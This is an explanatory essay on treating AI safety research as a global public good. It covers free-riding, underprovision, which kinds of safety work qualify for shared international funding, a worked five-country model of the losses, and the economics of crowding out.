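# AI safety as a global public good: free-riding, underprovision and the setting of international research priorities

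## What a public good is and how the idea reached AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to find, prevent and limit harm from AI systems. Much of it is hard to fund because once someone publishes a better way to test or control an AI system, every company and government can use it, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call such a good a public good. The idea helps explain why countries may spend too little on safety research when each decides alone. Since 2023, scientists and policy researchers have used it to argue that governments should fund some of that research together.

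### Four kinds of good

In economics, a good is anything people value, whether or not anyone sells it, including clean air and the absence of war. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and non-rival if it does not. It is excludable if a supplier can keep out people who do not pay, and non-excludable if that is impractical. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good.

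| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: an uncrowded toll bridge | Public good: street lighting |

A toll bridge is excludable because its owner can turn away drivers who refuse to pay, but it is non-rival when traffic is light because one more car doesn't hinder the others. At rush hour it becomes rival. Technology can also change a good's category, as scrambled signals did by making television broadcasts excludable. The word "public" describes the good, not who supplies it. A place in a state school is rival and excludable even though a government pays for it, and a private donor can supply a public good.

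A global public good is a public good whose benefits reach most or all countries, unlike street lighting, which serves one town, or an army, which defends one country. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example because every country is now free of the disease, no matter how much it contributed to the campaign.

### Free-riding and underprovision

Free-riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning. I do better to keep my money whether or not others produce the good, because if they do, I get it without paying, and if they don't, my contribution won't bring it about. The argument works only when my benefit depends mainly on what others give, my contribution costs me more than it returns to me, and my choice has little effect on theirs.

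When everyone reasons this way, some parties may contribute while the rest benefit without contributing, or nobody may contribute and the good is never produced. The second outcome is also a free-rider problem, even though nobody is free-riding, because there is no good to benefit from. A funder who looks only for countries that benefit from other countries' safety research will therefore miss the research that no country has begun.

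Group size also affects whether people provide a public good. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours would hardly manage it, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, lies between Hume's two cases, because a few companies and countries build it but nearly all countries are exposed to the results.

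Free-riding leads to underprovision, which means that supply stops while one more unit would still be worth more to everyone together than it costs. Suppose a government is considering another year of work on detecting deception by AI systems. It compares the cost with the benefit to its own citizens and declines if the cost is greater, even if the benefit to all countries combined would be several times the cost. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Underprovision does not mean that supply is zero, so a large amount of existing safety research does not refute the argument if the next project would still be worth more to the world than it costs.

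### What safety research covers and who does it

AI safety includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), evaluation (measuring what systems can do and how they behave) and monitoring (watching them in use). It also includes societal resilience (preparing institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm that the other measures fail to prevent).

In 2026 four kinds of organisation do most of this work: companies that build frontier AI, AI safety institutes, universities and charities. The companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, study their own systems. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. They go by various names, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Some of them work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which began in San Francisco in November 2024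 with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member.

A company has its own reasons to pay for safety, since customers dislike products that misbehave. But its accounts leave out the benefit to a rival that copies the method, or to a country that avoids an accident. Governments and charities can in principle consider those wider benefits, although a government still answers mainly to its own taxpayers.

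### From public finance to existential risk

Accounts of the modern theory of public goods usually start with *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, a three-page paper from 1954 by the American economist Paul Samuelson. It defined a public good by a single property, that one person's consumption subtracts nothing from anyone else's. Samuelson traced the ideas to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years. His paper added a mathematical statement of how much of such a good a society should have.

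That covers only non-rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the second property, non-excludability, to Richard Musgrave, a public finance specialist and friend of Samuelson. Musgrave had described free-riding in a long footnote in 1939. Thirty years later he published the definition now found in textbooks, which treats non-rivalry and non-excludability as separate features that need not occur together. The four-way table first appeared in 1973, in a book by Musgrave and his wife Peggy.

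Musgrave and Samuelson disagreed for years about whether non-excludability or non-rivalry mattered more. Musgrave held that markets fail because suppliers cannot charge people whom they cannot exclude. Samuelson replied that charging can be a mistake even where it is possible. For example, a toll on an empty road deters drivers whose journeys would have burdened nobody, and the benefit of those journeys is lost. By 1971 Musgrave had come to regard non-rivalry as the more basic property.

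Their dispute bears directly on AI safety. A company can keep a safety technique secret, so on a strict reading the technique is not a public good. Samuelson's point still applies, because others could use the technique at almost no extra cost. Keeping it secret is therefore a loss, as long as sharing it does no harm of its own.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson, another American economist, extended the free-riding argument from taxes and public services to any group whose members share an aim. Citing Musgrave, he defined a public good by the difficulty of excluding people from it. He allowed for exceptions to the argument, including what he called a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone.

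Within a country, the standard remedy for free-riding is taxation. No common authority can tax countries, and a separate literature grew up around this problem. Inge Kaul and colleagues at the United Nations Development Programme edited *Global Public Goods* in 1999. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, asked how incentives differ between global public goods. One capable country might deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas eradicating a disease requires success everywhere it survives.

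Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which *Global Policy* published in 2013, drew on this work. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life originating on Earth or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. He called reducing such risk "a global public good (i.e., non-excludable and non-rivalrous)" and argued that even a large nation that pays for it captures only a small part of the value. He added that, unlike with most public goods, nearly all the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot pay the present generation to take more care, so even a world government acting for everyone alive would do too little to reduce the risk.

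Bostrom used the phrase to explain a lack of motivation. He contrasts the value at stake with how little academics had written on the subject, and offers the free-rider argument as one of several explanations, alongside psychological biases and weak institutions. He treats AI only as one danger among others. The claim about future generations also depends on the moral premise that their interests count in deciding how much safety is enough. Readers who reject that premise can still accept the narrower argument about free-riding among countries today. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, later applied that narrower argument to disasters in general, arguing that individual nations will tend to underinvest in reducing the risk because doing so benefits everyone.

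### How AI policy took up the phrase

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) extended the public-good argument from existential risk to AI safety in a footnote: "Being a public good, AI safety may be underfunded by default". Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper used the point to support a jointly funded research body, the AI Safety Project. The footnote bases the likely underfunding on theory and gives no figure for the shortfall.

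A year after it appeared in a footnote, the phrase was used in the title of a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants agreed on the statement at the third meeting, held in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) holds that the worldwide nature of the risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, and the governance scholar Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's news report on the meeting, *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), also used the phrase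 in its headline.

With this phrase, the participants called on states to treat safety as a field for cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over what AI can do. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened the meeting to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and influenced several arms control treaties. Its author, Gardels, is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting. Pugwash shows that scientists can keep talking across a political divide, but it is weaker evidence that governments will share the cost of research.

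The statement made three proposals:

- Emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would register powerful models, report incidents and plan for crises.
- A safety assurance framework, which would oblige developers to make a convincing case that a highly capable system is safe before deploying it.
- Independent research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for a state to check what developers, and perhaps other states, claim about their systems.

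Only the last of these is mainly about research. The scientists proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for it, but the published texts differ on how large the funds should become. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. In the text that Gardels reproduced, the target is a third.

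The statement argues that safety is a public good because everyone is exposed to the risk, but it omits the economist's question of who would pay too little and why. It calls for funding from many governments and philanthropists to keep the research independent. That is a good reason, but a different one from free-riding. It would still hold if one rich country were willing to fund all the research, because other countries might not trust the results.

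The fullest examination of the idea is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), by sixteen researchers at institutions that included the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI. Their central claim is economic: "Markets may under-provide AI safety because its benefits are a public good", while the company that takes the precautions bears the costs. They sorted safety work by how well it fits the definition of a public good. They wanted to find out how the framing could help international cooperation and to draw up questions for further study, and they did not recommend particular policies.

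Blomquist and colleagues saw real uses for the phrase. It gives governments an economic reason to coordinate and to spend public money, and it points them towards institutions that have worked for health and the climate. They also saw ways in which it could backfire:

- If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may feel less pressure to act.
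- Companies that expect to give their results away may invest less in producing them.
- Poorer countries may suspect that shared safety rules will slow their own access to AI, much as many of them feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries.

The worry about responsibility applies less to research than to safety as a whole, because a government can require a developer to pay for testing its own product and still contribute to a common fund for better testing methods. The worry about company investment is harder to dismiss, because public money adds no research if it only replaces what a company would have spent.

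### Safe AI and AI itself

Chinese and United Nations statements often make a separate claim, that AI itself should be a global public good. This claim is about who gets access to the technology. Blomquist and colleagues describe several documents from 2024 that use the phrase in different senses. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed at the UN General Assembly that September, applies it to AI itself and ties AI to the UN's goals for health and education. The UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI applied it to pooled scientific knowledge, and also proposed a global fund to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not. Chinese usage also varies. A report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, dealt with knowledge and skills for governing AI.

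The claim that AI itself is a global public good is mostly wrong as a description of AI today. Companies charge for their best systems and can cut users off. Governments restrict hardware sales, and Ho and colleagues noted American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Computing power is also rival, because a processor working on one person's request cannot serve another at the same time. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained system for anyone to download, comes closer to the definition, although users still need computers to run it. People who call AI a global public good mostly mean that it should become one, which would take subsidies and a willingness to share.

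Countries that pay nothing for AI safety benefit from it anyway. If research prevents an AI system from causing a worldwide disaster, a country with no AI industry escapes the disaster too.

Widening access to AI and making it safe can conflict. Publishing the weights of a powerful model lets more people use it, but the developer can no longer recall the model if it proves dangerous. The two aims also need different spending, with access requiring computers, training and software in local languages, and safety requiring research into testing and control. A government that signs a declaration calling AI a global public good has endorsed wider access without agreeing to pay for any safety research.

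## Deciding which safety work is a public good

A government that wants to pay for shared safety research must first decide which research to share. The word "safety" covers published papers, rented computers and the absence of disaster, which are different kinds of good. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Can others use it without leaving less for anyone else?
2. Can its owner keep them out?
3. Does its owner profit enough to do the work anyway?
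4. Do its benefits cross borders?

Questions 1 and 2 apply the definition of a public good. Question 3 tests whether shared funding would add anything, and question 4 tests whether that funding should come from more than one country. All four need a specific object, such as one dataset or testing tool, because a whole field, such as alignment, contains too many kinds of good for a single answer.

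The answer to question 1 depends on what existing users would lose if one more user were added. A second laboratory can follow a published method without depriving the first of it, but it cannot use computing time that the first has taken.

The answer to question 2 can change quickly. A dataset on a company's servers is excludable until the company posts it online. Legal protection may only delay the change. Blomquist and colleagues note that intellectual property can restrict a new safety technique for a while, but that the knowledge eventually influences practice across a field accustomed to free preprints and open-source code. A funder should therefore ask whether an owner wants to keep others out and how long it could do so.

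Question 3 is whether the owner's private gain from the work, through sales, a better reputation or fewer lawsuits, exceeds its cost. If it does, the work will probably happen without help, even if everyone else benefits too. This is the hardest question to answer from outside, because a company knows its own gains better than a funder does and has a reason to understate them when it applies for a grant.

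For question 4, the Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?* gives two definitions. Inge Kaul and Ronald Mendoza define global public goods by their reach: their benefits extend to all countries, people and generations. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods starts from issues that countries acting alone mostly cannot or will not deal with adequately. Reach is the better test here, because to use the Task Force's definition a funder would already have to know whether countries need to act together, which is what the funder is trying to find out.

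### Seven items sorted

| Item | Others can use it without loss? | Owner can keep them out? | Owner profits enough anyway? | Benefits cross borders? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | Yes | No | For small refinements, often; for exploratory work, rarely | Yes | Global public good |
| Open evaluation tool | Yes, but its test questions wear out | Only from questions held back | Rarely | Yes | Global public good that needs upkeep |
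| Safety dataset | Yes | Until release | Sometimes | Mostly, less so across languages | Club good before release, public good after |
| Company's unpublished safeguards | Yes, if shared | Yes | Often | Wherever the product is in use | Club good |
| Computing power for safety research | No | Yes | Yes, by renting it out | Only through the research | Private good |
| Access to a frontier model | Yes, until capacity runs short | Yes | Yes, from paying customers | If the company and governments allow it | Club good |
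| No catastrophe happens | Yes | No | No | Yes | Close to a pure global public good |

Evaluation tools are hard to classify. Many rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI systems. Any number of people can read a benchmark, but one developer can spoil it for everyone by training on it. In the model that Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a question's power to tell good systems from better ones depends on how close its difficulty is to what the best systems can manage and on whether developers have trained on it or tuned their systems to it. The model multiplies the value the question would have if unseen by (1 − *z*), where *z* measures its exposure from 0 to 1. At an exposure of 0.8, for example, the question keeps only a fifth of its value.

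Full openness is therefore a mistake for this item. Esposito and Zhang recommend that an independent body hold the live questions and keep them secret, while the testers' methods for choosing, checking and retiring them are published. The public good is then the trustworthy result, which needs ongoing funding because new questions must replace old ones. Esposito and Zhang expect that cost to rise as AI improves, since harder questions need scarcer experts. On micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. Those rates cover many kinds of task on one company's platform, so they suggest the direction of costs but not how much a good test costs to write.

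A company can keep an unpublished safeguard to itself, but if the safeguard fails, the harm may reach people who never used the product. This could happen, for example, if a filter stops blocking requests for help with weapons.

Paying customers can usually only send questions to a frontier model. Some safety researchers need access to the model's inner workings, which companies seldom sell, so a research fund may have to negotiate for it.

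### The outcome and what goes into it

Avoiding an AI catastrophe benefits even the countries that contributed nothing to it. It falls short of a pure global public good only because some disasters would be regional. The items above it in the table are possible means of achieving it, and most are excludable, at least for a time.

The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in health, between "final" public goods, which are outcomes such as the eradication of polio, and "intermediate" ones, which contribute to those outcomes (reproduced in Ress, 2013, *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*). Some contributions are private goods, such as a dose of polio vaccine, because a dose given to one child is no longer available for another.

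Blomquist and colleagues similarly separate a core good from the tools for supplying it. They describe computing power, research funding and specialist talent as rival and excludable, while the knowledge that research produces is often public. A fund can therefore sensibly buy private goods if it uses them to produce public ones. Such purchases are still needed even though there is a market in computing power, because safety researchers can rent processors only if someone gives them the money, and most of the people who would benefit from their results aren't paying for them.

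### Other ways to divide the field

Blomquist and colleagues sort AI safety into three levels. The technical level consists of safe and reliable systems and the tools and protocols for testing them. Unlike clean air, these are things people have to build and maintain. Some of the work also makes AI more capable, which gives rival states a reason to withhold it. The knowledge level is scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it. The institutional level consists of rules and procedures, such as plans for responding to an accident, which one country can copy from another without weakening the original.

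At every level, something easy to copy depends on something scarce. A ministry can download another country's incident plan in a minute and still have no one able to carry it out. A funder therefore can't tell from an item's level alone whether it is a public good, but knowing the level helps the funder notice which scarce input is missing.

They also list seven things the public good could be. Four are technical safety, scientific understanding, the ability to govern AI, and the infrastructure for developing it. Participants in a December 2024 workshop added human agency (people's power to make meaningful choices), a shared stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity. They do not choose among the seven, and say that useful governance may need several at once.

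Under the four questions, scientific understanding and shared safety knowledge qualify as public goods once researchers publish them. Development infrastructure does not, because much of it is computers and trained staff. The paper calls it non-excludable because development resources are "openly accessible", but that describes a goal, not the present situation. The paper's case for beneficial AI systems has the same weakness. Human agency is an outcome, like the avoidance of catastrophe, but a national government can protect part of it on its own, for example by guaranteeing that a human decides its citizens' welfare claims.

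The framing also affects how the money is spent. A fund for "scientific understanding" would pay for research, whereas one for "development infrastructure" could spend everything on data centres and still meet its stated purpose.

### Do developers free-ride on safety data?

On datasets, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* a public data trust, a national body that would collect training data and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would instead pay for what they called safety-enhancing data and give it away. Their example is a record of people's preferences between a model's answers, which developers use to train the model to be less harmful.

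One argument starts from the premise that safety is a public good. Data that contributes to safety is often very expensive to collect, and a developer that takes the time to collect it may lose customers to one that does not. Developers therefore have an incentive to free-ride and may collect too little.

This conflates free-riding with cutting corners. A developer free-rides if it waits for a rival to publish a dataset and then uses it, but one that releases a product without bothering about safety is cutting corners, whether or not anyone else has useful data. The paper's one example, an aggressive and manipulative chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, is closer to corner-cutting. Free data would make safety cheaper for both developers, but it would not force a company in a hurry to use it.

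The proposal would also let outsiders inspect public data for faults, a benefit that doesn't depend on free-riding. Some datasets are unsuitable for release, though. According to the proposal, building a filter against violent images probably requires examples of them, and the trust would keep hazardous material apart from its main collection.

Chan and colleagues admit that their claim about competition depends on how customers react to unsafe products, which they think needs more study. If customers punish developers severely for such products, developers already have a good reason to collect the data.

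### If safety is just product quality

Airlines and carmakers spend money on safety partly because customers avoid dangerous products. One argument is that AI companies will do the same, so a public fund would pay for work they already have reason to do.

Whether safety work is a public good depends on the kind of accident it prevents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Markets deal best with small, frequent harm to customers. For example, chatbots that state falsehoods as fact annoy their users and discourage banks from relying on them, so a company that fixed this would gain a large advantage. A precaution against a disaster that may never happen brings in few extra customers, and a start-up short of cash has little reason to prioritize it.

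Research divides in the same way. Companies have repeatedly refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, because the refinements improve their products. Trout expects companies to do too little exploratory work, such as searching for designs with provable safety guarantees, because it costs a lot at the outset and competitors can use the results.

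Trout's evidence of neglect is suggestive. It includes press reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the survey's examples of such research included biased AI decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that research on rare catastrophes is what is neglected, but a change of wording is weak evidence for that, and the survey measured opinion rather than spending. Trout also works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, though the distinction between common faults and rare disasters does not depend on that remedy.

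Even ordinary product quality can have a public-good problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that supplies an AI system to several competing businesses. The model showed that the supplier may invest too little in safety because the work benefits all of those businesses and the supplier cannot charge for the full benefit. The model leaves out catastrophic risks.

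The product-quality objection therefore removes these items from a list for shared funding:

- Small refinements to alignment methods, even if the company publishes them.
- Safeguards that mainly protect a company's own customers.
- Datasets for correcting faults that customers notice.
- Computing power and model access for a company's own product testing.

Exploratory alignment methods and open evaluation tools stay on the list, as do datasets about rare or hidden dangers.

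### If the problem is harm to outsiders

Another objection accepts that markets fail but proposes a different remedy. When a factory pollutes a river and harms people downstream, the usual response is to make the factory stop or pay, and few people would ask the victims' governments to fund its filters instead.

Much harm from AI fits this description. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that enables someone to make intimate images of a person without their consent. The price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victim. The report adds that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability, a legal duty to compensate those harmed, would make the company pay for some of the harm. Trout finds that liability matters more for outsiders than for customers, who can at least take their business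 elsewhere.

This objection removes the rest of a company's own safeguards from the list, including those that protect strangers. It also removes routine testing of the company's models and the data and computing power needed for it. If an international fund paid for these, taxpayers would cover a cost the developer should bear.

The search for safety methods that nobody has yet found remains a public good even with regulation and liability. A regulator can order a company to install a safeguard only if one exists. Liability gives companies a reason to look for new ones, but whoever finds one still bears the cost of the search, while competitors can copy the result. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it owns. Trout judged in 2025 that the largest technology companies could meet a $20 billion claim but that many AI start-ups might not, although he considered other distortions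 at least as important. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear the claim.

Regulation also increases the need for evaluation tools. Esposito and Zhang point out that the European Union's AI Act and Britain's government testing depend partly on benchmarks that measure what they appear to measure. If a benchmark no longer does, a dangerous system could pass it and satisfy the rules.

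Liability can sometimes lead private companies to supply shared research. Trout describes how car insurers, who pay for crashes whichever maker built the car, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people. AI insurers might eventually do something similar. But Trout regards such cooperation as the exception and does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to the products they insure.

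Given both objections, shared funding is justified for exploratory alignment methods, open evaluation tools, and datasets about dangers for which neither customers nor courts are likely to punish developers. Computing power and model access qualify only as inputs to that work.

### When everything labelled "safety" counts as public

A safe world is a public good, but work labelled "safety" may not be, and overlooking this difference is the main sorting error. Suppose that several governments put $100 million into a safety fund and announce it all as spending on a global public good. The fund gives $50 million to a company for filters on its own chatbot, $30 million to university researchers for computing time and $20 million to developers of open evaluation tools. The company needs the filters to sell its product and will keep them secret, so half the money buys no public good and probably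 no additional research. The computing time counts only if the researchers publish what they learn, so the fund's actual spending on public goods is between $20 million and $50 million.

The error usually shows in the grant application. Asked who will be able to use the results, the applicant describes the hoped-for outcome, preventing catastrophe, instead of what the grant will fund. There may be no planned release date, or the work may already be in the company's product plans. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a related practice, "safety-washing", in which developers use the language of safety to describe advances in AI capabilities.

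Funders can also overcorrect by refusing to buy computing power because it is a private good, which may leave researchers unable to produce public goods. It is better to pay for the computing power and require grantees to publish their work, except for test questions still in use and material that would be dangerous to release.

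## Calculating what free-riding costs

Because of free-riding, countries fail to do some research that would be worth more to all of them together than it would cost. The loss is the value of that research minus its cost.

### Two rules for when to stop

Economists call the value of one more unit its marginal benefit (MB) and the cost of one more unit its marginal cost (MC). Suppose that *n* countries benefit from the same research. Country 1, acting alone, funds research until

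MB₁ = MC

The best total for all of them satisfies a different equation:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

This is Samuelson's condition, from his 1954 paper. The benefits add up because the good is non-rival, so each unit of research serves every country at once.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied both equations to military alliances, whose members all gain from deterring a common enemy. They concluded that if each member follows the first equation, the alliance will always supply too little defence, as long as the members still place some value on having more.

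### An example with five countries

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Five countries, A to E, each benefit from the total amount of safety research, *G*. The research is worth *b* × ln(*G*) billion dollars to each country, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* measures how much the country has at stake. Each unit of research costs $1 billion.

Because the formula is logarithmic, each unit of research adds less value than the one before it. Each doubling of *G* is worth about $6.9 billion to A and $0.7 billion to D, whatever the starting level. The formula arbitrarily sets the value at zero when *G* is one unit, so only differences in value are meaningful.

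| Country | *b* | Units it would fund if nobody else paid | Value to it of the 11th unit | Value to it of going from 10 units to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | $953 million | $6.9 billion |
| B | 6 | 6 | $572 million | $4.2 billion |
| C | 2 | 2 | $191 million | $1.4 billion |
| D | 1 | 1 | $95 million | $0.7 billion |
| E | 1 | 1 | $95 million | $0.7 billion |
| All five | 20 | | $1,906 million | $13.9 billion |

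The marginal benefit to each country is *b*/*G*. Country A therefore stops at 10 units, where 10/*G* = 1. Another unit would then be worth only $0.6 billion to B and less to the others, so none of them pays anything and A pays for all 10 units. Samuelson's condition is that the five countries' marginal benefits sum to the marginal cost, so 20/*G* = 1 and the best total is 20 units.

The eleventh unit would cost $1 billion and be worth $1.9 billion to the five countries together. But A would receive only $953 million of that benefit, so it would lose $47 million by paying for the unit alone. It therefore declines, and the other four have even less reason to pay.

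Going from 10 units to 20 would cost $10 billion and bring benefits of $13.9 billion. Free-riding therefore costs these countries the net gain of about $3.9 billion. This loss is much smaller than the $10 billion funding gap because closing the gap uses money the countries could have spent on something else. Presenting the whole gap as the loss would overstate it by a factor of more than two.

The loss also depends on how evenly the countries share the stake. If all five had a *b* of 4, the best total would still be 20 units, but they would fund only 4 in total and the loss would rise to $16.2 billion. Twenty countries with a *b* of 1 each would fund one unit in total and lose $40.9 billion. Free-riding does the least damage when one country has so much at stake that it pays for a large share of the research anyway.

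### Why the country with most at stake pays

Countries A to E are a privileged group in Olson's sense, because A pays even if nobody else does. Such a group gets some of the good, but it can still fall well short of the best total. It also shares the cost unevenly. Country A pays the whole cost and receives half of the benefit, while B pays nothing and receives 30%.

Olson and Zeckhauser explained this with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. If each kept buying as much defence as it had before the alliance, together they would have more than either thought worth the price, so both would cut back. Big Atlantis would stop cutting when the total fell to the amount it would have bought alone. At that level, Little Atlantis would have no reason to buy any.

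The same thing happens with the five countries. If each funded the amount it would choose on its own, the total would be 10 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 20, which happens to be the best total because the formula is logarithmic. But at 20 units, the last dollar of research is worth only 50 cents to A and 30 cents to B. All five save money by cutting back, until A funds 10 units and the others fund none.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory using 1964 data for 14 NATO members. They predicted that larger economies would spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, and found a rank correlation of 0.49 between national income and that percentage. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. The result held after they allowed for income per person. By their figures, the United States had about 60% of the members' combined income and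 did about 71% of their defence spending.

The test is rough because a country's defence budget also pays for things unrelated to its allies. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but spent 7.7% of its income on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory allows for this, because a country will spend more on a shared good if the same spending also serves the country's own purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation in their data rises to about 0.73.

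This finding became known as the exploitation of the great by the small. The small countries need not be acting dishonestly, and a larger ally may have trouble making them contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that the large country loses more if it carries out a threat to withdraw its own contribution, and has less to gain from winning the argument, since a small ally can add only a little.

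Looking back on the article, Zeckhauser listed forces that can reduce the imbalance, including pressure from the largest member. Such pressure works better when the sums are small and an appeal to fairness carries more weight. That is mildly encouraging for AI safety research, which costs far less than national defence.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a privileged group for AI safety, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They warn that uncoordinated decisions could also intensify a race between those powers. Another weakness of relying on one country is that its government may change its mind. If A came to think the danger half as likely and its *b* fell from 10 to 5, B would have the most at stake. The total would fall from 10 units to 6, and B would pay for all of them.

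Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and even a rich government has a low *b* if it doubts the danger. An asteroid on course for Earth would leave less room for such doubts, and according to Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, it would be in a single country's interest to pay the full cost of deflecting it.

### When a gift adds no research

Suppose a foundation outside the five countries pays for 3 units of research. Country A still wants a total of 10 units, so it cuts its own spending from $10 billion to $7 billion, and the total stays at 10. The foundation has in effect given A $3 billion to spend on other things, and B, C, D and E are no better off. Economists call this crowding out. In this example, a gift adds no research until it exceeds $10 billion, and a gift of $12 billion adds only $2 billion worth.

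*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (Warr, 1983) proved a related result about moving money between contributors. If two countries both fund research and $1 billion passes from one to the other, the recipient raises its contribution by $1 billion and the other cuts its own by the same amount. The total does not change, even if the two countries value research very differently.

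The proof is short. Take one public good, with the price of a unit set at 1. Each country divides its income *y* between its own consumption *c* and its contribution *g*, so *y* = *c* + *g*. A country that contributes has balanced the two uses of its money, which means that its consumption depends only on prices and on the total *G*. Call that amount *f*(*G*). Adding up the budgets of all the contributors gives

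total income = *G* + the sum of every country's *f*(*G*)

The equation no longer contains the incomes of individual countries, so *G* stays the same as long as total income does. Each country's own consumption therefore stays the same too, and its contribution rises or falls by the full amount of the transfer.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended the analysis and found that small transfers among contributors leave the total contributed unchanged, but larger ones can change it by changing who contributes. The same reasoning applies to an international fund financed by the contributors themselves. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) give the example of a government that taxes two households and spends the money on a good they already support. The households cut their own giving by the same amount, so the tax adds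 nothing unless it is large enough to reduce their giving to zero.

Olson and Zeckhauser treat free supply from others as equivalent to a rise in income. If a government would spend two cents of every extra dollar of income on safety research, a $3 billion gift from outside the group would raise total research spending by $60 million. In the five-country example, the increase is zero because the formula makes A's demand for research independent of its income.

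Crowding out this complete is a worst case, and it depends on assumptions that often fail:

- **Everyone affected was already contributing.** Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the later literature, describe a group of three in which only one member contributes. If each of the others gives that member a dollar, it has two dollars more and will usually spend part of them on the shared good. All three may end up better off.
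- **Contributors care only about the total.** A government may also want the credit, the trained staff or the influence that comes from running its own programme. It then has a reason to keep spending when others give. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) argues that assuming otherwise has untenable implications.
- **There is only one public good.** Warr's proof does not carry over directly to two or more, and safety research contains many.
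- **The good reaches everyone.** Allouch finds that the result has limited scope when people benefit only from their neighbours' contributions, as countries might from safety tests in a shared language.
- **Spending leaves prices alone.** *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* finds that the result fails when contributors take account of their effect on prices, even if all the countries are identical. A large national programme could have such an effect by driving up researchers' pay.

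Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors don't know one another's circumstances, a dollar of outside money can displace less than a dollar of other contributions, exactly a dollar, or more.

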